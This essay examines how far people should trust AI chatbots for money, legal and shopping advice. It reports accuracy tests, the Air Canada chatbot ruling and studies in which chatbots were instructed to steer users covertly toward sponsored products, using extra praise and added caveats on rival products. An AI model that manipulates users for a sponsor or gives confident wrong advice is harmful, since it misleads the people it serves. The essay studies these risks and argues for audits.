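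The researchers measured beliefs, not what people did with their money, and they used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-5.2 recommended diversified funds in Choukhmane's simulation without being told to correct people, but it was responding to requests for advice rather than statements of belief.

### How chatbots score on money questions

In an April 2025 test of four chatbots on 12 financial questions, GPT-4o scored highest with 5 and Gemini 2 lowest with 1.5, according to VICE. The chatbots made some errors in simple addition and others in reasoning. For example, Mind Matters (2025) reports that all four calculated the return on buying a home without counting the rent the owner would save. Developers have since replaced these models.

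Newer models still make many mistakes. In July 2026 Saturn, a UK company that makes software for financial advisers, had a financial-planning specialist test 18 models on 121 questions, five times each. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* reports that the 17 current models averaged 43 percent overall, 54 percent on simple questions and 12 percent on complex ones. Free models averaged 37 percent and paid ones about 51 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 61 percent, according to Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money*. Saturn's customers compete with chatbots for clients, so it isn't a neutral tester.

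The headline of Randall (2026), *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, overstates these results. An answer failed if it left out one number, time limit, rule or warning that a qualified adviser would think necessary, so the failures include incomplete answers as well as false ones. If an answer needs six such items, and a model gets each one right 87 percent of the time independently of the others, it gets all six right only 43 percent of the time (0.87⁶).

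An omission can still do serious harm. One model advised paying off the debts with the highest interest rates first, which is good general advice, but it didn't mention that falling behind on rent or council tax can have worse consequences in the UK than an expensive credit card debt. Other answers were false, including claims that a student's loan repayments would stop if she left the UK permanently and that a mortgage payment holiday wouldn't affect a borrower's credit score. Mint also reports that the models rarely indicated when they were unsure.

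The UK consumer organisation Which?, which sells financial guidance, asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common money questions. Its experts gave the tools average marks for accuracy of between 58 and 67 percent, which isn't the same as the share of answers that were correct. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that didn't exist and sent someone looking for a lost pension to a service that had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted out-of-date tax rates. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, three of the tools gave information that didn't apply there.

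All five tools did ask for more information when the question was how much someone could borrow for a mortgage, though two asked only about salary, not the deposit. Nobody can answer that question without knowing the borrower's income. A chatbot can give a plausible answer about two-year and five-year deals without knowing whether the couple will move, so the need to ask is easier to miss.

Google objected that 15 questions were too few, and OpenAI said ChatGPT gave different answers in its own tests with web search switched on. The rankings seem unstable. Perplexity came joint last overall with 60 percent, but it had come first with 71 percent in September 2025, when Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six tools. The questions were different, so the lower score doesn't show that Perplexity got worse.

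In the 2025 test, the researchers also included a deliberate mistake by asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules.

In a survey of 4,189 UK adults, Which? found that 47 percent of those who used AI to search the web trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Which? describes a mismatch between this trust and the tools' scores. But like the health polls, the survey didn't measure how often people expected the answers to be right, so it can't show how large the mismatch is.

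### Legal advice from chatbots and lawyers

The same test found errors in legal advice. Gemini recommended withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract, which would weaken their position in the dispute.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would rather act on legal advice from an LLM or from a lawyer. They wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, based on the kind people ask online, and got answers from GPT-4o and three lawyers. Each participant read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them. In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants knew who had written each answer. The second experiment, with 78 people, repeated only the condition in which the source was hidden.

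| | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source of the advice, they were more confident about acting on GPT-4o's than on lawyers', though the differences were small. When they did know, their ratings of the two did not differ reliably. The gap narrowed mainly because people who knew the source rated the lawyers' advice higher, while they rated GPT-4o's only slightly higher. People therefore seem to have trusted the lawyers' advice more because it came from lawyers, without penalizing GPT-4o's for coming from an LLM.

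Participants who weren't told the source of the advice may still have guessed it. In a third experiment, 110 other people could tell GPT-4o's answers from lawyers' more often than chance, whereas participants in the medical study could not tell GPT-3's answers from doctors'. Participants in the legal experiments were also reading about other people's problems, and someone facing eviction might want a lawyer regardless of how the advice was written.

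Schneiders and colleagues measured how confident people were in acting on the advice, not whether it was correct. The preference for GPT-4o may be harmful, because some of its answers conflict with the lawyers'. In one case, a man had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted that name and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained that one instead.

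In another case, someone wanted a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or in a conservation area or national park. If the lawyer is right and none of these exceptions applies, a client who followed GPT-4o's advice would give up a fence they were entitled to build. Some participants may have felt less confident acting on the lawyer's advice because the client hadn't said whether the property was protected, and they would have to find out first.

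## Sponsored recommendations, company chatbots and who answers for bad advice

Advice can be bad because the adviser makes a mistake, as GPT-4o may have done with the fence, or because a seller pays the adviser to favour a product. Irlenbusch cites a model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in which trustworthiness consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Most of the experiments described so far tested ability, or competence. Benevolence and integrity are closer to loyalty, which means serving the person who asks rather than someone else.

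An adviser can be competent without being loyal. Suppose a lender pays the company behind the mortgage chatbot to promote its five-year deal. The couple first test the chatbot by asking what an early-repayment charge is and how a larger deposit affects the rate, and it answers both questions correctly. It would have given the same answers without a sponsor, because the lender gains nothing from wrong ones. The couple therefore learn nothing about the chatbot's loyalty from the test, though they will probably trust it more. They would learn more by asking a question on which their interests and the lender's differ, such as which deal suits people who expect to move.

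### Experiments on steering

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which people chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one product subtly, without lying, and varied which one. They estimate that about 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. If steering works equally well in both directions, favouring a product wins it about 18 more buyers in every 100 than a neutral assistant would.

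About 61 percent of participants had noticed the steering when the researchers asked about it. It still influenced them, though it had more effect on those who hadn't noticed. Nobody bought anything, and developers have long since replaced GPT-4.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested newer models. They asked 2,012 US adults who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search page, while others talked to a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The software randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

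| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

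Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no measurable difference to what people chose. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, which means it persuaded nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen something else. Results did not differ measurably between the five models.

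Only 22 percent of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 15 percent did when the chatbot hid its aim. But hiding the aim made the chatbot much less effective for the sponsor, raising sponsored choices by 14 points over the neutral chatbot instead of 34.

In the transcripts, the chatbots praised sponsored books, tied them to the reader's tastes and wrote about 67 more words on each one than on the others. They seldom invented facts, but they did add caveats to the unsponsored books or describe them flatly, and these two tactics were most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. The researchers didn't vary the tactics separately, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier findings that people take length as a sign of accuracy and are warier of hedged answers.

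#### Whether the steering did any harm

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. But the software had picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they suited people as well as the others did. A real sponsor may be paying because its product is more expensive or worse than its rivals', and steering buyers toward it would then leave them with a worse deal.

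The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. Most of them evidently cared little about the book, and people may be harder to steer when they choose a mortgage. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, the most obvious way to check the chatbot's claims.

When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in each group with a persuasive chatbot. In the search group it fell by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

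#### What the labels changed

With labels and a warning, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless, because the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a slight increase to a cut of about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even a cut of 12 points would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book, compared with 27 percent of those who used the neutral chatbot.

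The researchers measured detection by asking people whether the chatbot had seemed biased. Someone who read a label but thought the recommendation fair could reasonably answer no, so the detection score of 35 percent may understate how many people saw the labels.

A label on a promoted book also leaves the rest of the conversation unmarked, so a reader who discounts the praise for that book may still believe the caveats about its rivals. Some chatbots even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. *LLMAdBench* (2026) points out that an advert inside an answer may read smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one. Companies may therefore be reluctant to make labels more prominent.

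### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, puts the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the adverts were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. The adverts appear only on the free plan and the cheaper "Go" plan.

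According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts they have responded to. It labels adverts as sponsored, keeps them visually separate from the answer and does not place them near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. It also promises that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

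If OpenAI keeps that promise, its adverts are closer to the neutral chatbot in Salvi's experiment than to the persuasive ones. Users can't check whether it does, and outside auditors would need access to the system's instructions and records. In March OpenAI reported that the adverts had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without describing the metrics. Steady trust wouldn't show that the answers had remained independent, because trust would also stay steady if they changed and nobody noticed.

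*OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a test of a newer format, in which people who click an advert start chatting with an agent that a business sponsors. Some US businesses can use a free version, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*. OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions and product list, and labels the chat separately. Customers pay on the business's own website.

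These agents resemble Salvi's labelled persuasion, but have the advantage that the whole conversation is labelled. A customer can also return to ordinary ChatGPT for a second opinion, though this is useful only if OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's answers independent of advertisers.

Google has placed adverts in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, since May 2025. In October 2026 it announced adverts in ten more countries and, in the United States, in replies to follow-up questions, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*. Google labels the adverts "Sponsored" and says that people click on sponsored and unsponsored items in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. This may be because the adverts are as relevant as the other items, or because shoppers aren't telling them apart.

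The adverts are also becoming more numerous and more personal. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, reports four sponsored placements in a single answer. In March Google did not show adverts to people who had connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode, but it has since begun testing adverts for these users. According to a help page quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*, Google may use summaries and inferences from those apps to show adverts, but will not base them directly on the inbox.

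### What buyers did with a chatbot that had no sponsor

A chatbot can leave shoppers worse off even when nobody has paid for favourable recommendations. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 adults in New York and New Jersey to find the event they would most like to attend among roughly 4,000 listed on Ticketmaster. One group used ordinary filters and a search box, another used only a chatbot, and a third had both.

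To measure how much people valued their choice, the researchers had them pick between a ticket and cash in a series of comparisons, with cash amounts of up to $50. One participant in 20 then received what they had picked in a randomly selected comparison, so anyone who exaggerated the ticket's value risked getting it when they would have preferred the money.

| | Filters | Chatbot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
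| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Average search time, in minutes | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the event, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

People with only the chatbot valued their event less than people with both tools, and this difference was statistically reliable. Their valuations did not differ reliably from those of people with only ordinary filters. The evidence that a chatbot alone is worse than ordinary search therefore comes from the extra time people spent and the lower ratings they gave, not from the amounts of money they turned down.

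People looking for a particular artist, venue or team did as well with the chatbot as with the other tools, but people who were browsing did worse. Without a menu of what was available, they asked for kinds of event that weren't in the catalogue or searched too narrowly, and they often took one of the first suggestions. Newer models didn't help, but every model received the same list of events from the search software and only worded the reply.

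Someone who can't see the full range of options also can't see what a chatbot has left out, which would make it easier for a sponsor to steer their choice. Satisfaction ratings won't always reveal the problem. In Allu and Kagan's experiment, ratings and valuations mostly agreed. In Salvi's, people who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than people who used the search page, but they were no more likely to keep the book.

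### When a company's chatbot gets its own rules wrong

People who ask an airline's chatbot about its refund policy have good reason to expect the right answer, since the airline wrote the policy. They are also trying to get something done, not looking for mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether people notice when such chatbots invent facts. They distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it) from reliance. A customer can doubt an answer and act on it anyway, or check it and still miss the error.

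All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. If an intervention fails to reduce reliance, these studies usually can't show whether people had no doubts or had doubts but didn't check. Few involved a real organisation's chatbot, so they don't establish whether a familiar logo makes customers less careful.

General warnings had weak and mixed effects, as in the experiments on disclaimers. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, and in one study it helped them catch errors on three kinds of task. An airline could warn customers that its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong, though a company that knew this would have a strong reason to fix the chatbot instead. Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared topics within one experiment, so nobody has shown that people check an answer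 about, say, a contract term more carefully than one about opening hours.

#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, considered such a mistake in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a discount afterwards, but the airline's policy did not allow late claims.

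Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for misleading information on its own website. Having the correct policy elsewhere on the site did not excuse the airline. On this reasoning, customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another.

Courts in several countries have similarly faulted lawyers for failing to check citations that AI had invented, rather than excusing the error as a fault in the tool. Blanchard and colleagues infer that a company gains only limited protection by disclosing that its chatbot may be wrong. However, a small-claims ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

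The ruling also leaves harder cases unresolved. Air Canada was speaking about its own fares on its own site. If a general-purpose chatbot had made the same mistake, the airline would not have made the statement, and the passenger would have had to argue that the chatbot's developer owed him accurate information. The Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar question about medical advice. OpenAI's business agents fall between a company's own chatbot and a general-purpose one, because the business supplies the instructions and OpenAI builds and runs the agent.

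### What could justify trust

When people can't judge advice by its results, they need some other reason to trust the adviser. In Irlenbusch's summary, Jacovi and colleagues proposed in 2021 that trust is warranted when it is causally connected to how trustworthy the system actually is. One way to apply this is to ask whether people would stop trusting the adviser if it got worse.

Suppose the couple trust the mortgage chatbot because it sounds confident. Their trust is unwarranted, even if the advice is excellent and no lender has paid for recommendations, because the chatbot would sound just as confident if one had. If they trust it because an independent tester would have found and published any bias, their trust is warranted, because they would have stopped trusting the chatbot if it were biased.

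#### Duties, liability and licences

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put the client's interests first. An adviser with this duty may not recommend the five-year deal for the commission when the two-year deal suits the couple better. The duty doesn't make the adviser competent, and it has little effect if nobody can tell when the adviser breaks it.

Liability has the same weakness. Suppose a lender pays a company £500 for each couple its chatbot steers into a five-year deal, and the deal costs couples who move early £3,000. If only one in ten of those couples sues successfully for the loss, the company pays an average of £300 in compensation for each £500 it earns from them. At least one in six would have to win before steering stopped being profitable. Liability is weakest for advice that people are least able to judge. The Air Canada passenger discovered the mistake when the airline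 refused the discount, but the mortgage couple might never learn that the chatbot had steered them.

A licence typically shows that an adviser has passed an examination, but most examination questions don't involve a sponsor's interests, so a sponsored adviser would also answer them correctly. The threat of losing the licence does more to encourage loyalty to clients, but only if a regulator can detect biased advice.

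#### Independent tests

A tester who pools many answers can detect bias as well as inaccuracy. Suppose five lenders offer equally good deals and one has paid for promotion. A neutral chatbot recommends that lender to 20 percent of borrowers, and a sponsored one recommends it to 60 percent. A borrower who receives one recommendation can't tell which chatbot it came from. A tester who submits questions from 100 invented borrowers would expect about 20 recommendations for the paying lender from the neutral chatbot and about 60 from the sponsored one. Chance would typically shift either figure by only 4 or 5, so the tester would be very unlikely to confuse the two.

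The test has to cover the product that customers use. A chatbot that draws on past conversations may treat an invented borrower differently from a real one, and the company may change its instructions the day after the test. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors examine the instructions as well as the chatbot's behaviour. They also suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommending from selling, or could restrict the persuasive techniques shopping chatbots use.

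#### What the law requires

European law relies partly on disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as Blanchard and colleagues describe it, requires that users be informed and AI-generated content be identifiable. Salvi's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, but most didn't notice that it was promoting certain books. The Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but Werner and colleagues interpret that ban as not covering advertising.

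In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission regulates online advertising under Section 5 of the FTC Act. When Werner and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still unclear how Section 5 applied to conversational assistants. They recommended guidance like the letter the commission sent to search engines in 2002, when search results and adverts were similarly hard to tell apart.

#### Whether guarantees change what people do

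In the legal and health experiments, people thought better of advice labelled as a lawyer's or a nurse's. But those labels imply training and experience as well as a licence and legal duties, so the results can't show how much the licence and duties contributed.

Irlenbusch reviews experiments on accountability, most of which study the person who uses the machine rather than the company that supplies it. In one, people received milder punishment for a task that went badly if they had delegated it to a machine rather than to a person. If customers react the same way, a company could escape some blame for bad advice by having a machine give it, unless the law holds the company responsible, as the Canadian tribunal did. In another study, experienced workers were more averse to algorithms because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice.

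That second result suggests that people may become less careful when someone else would pay for a mistake. The checking rule predicts the same, because a promise of full compensation reduces the loss that a check would prevent. A passenger whose refund is guaranteed can reasonably skip the fare rules, but someone who asks whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner should still call the pharmacist, because compensation would come after the harm.
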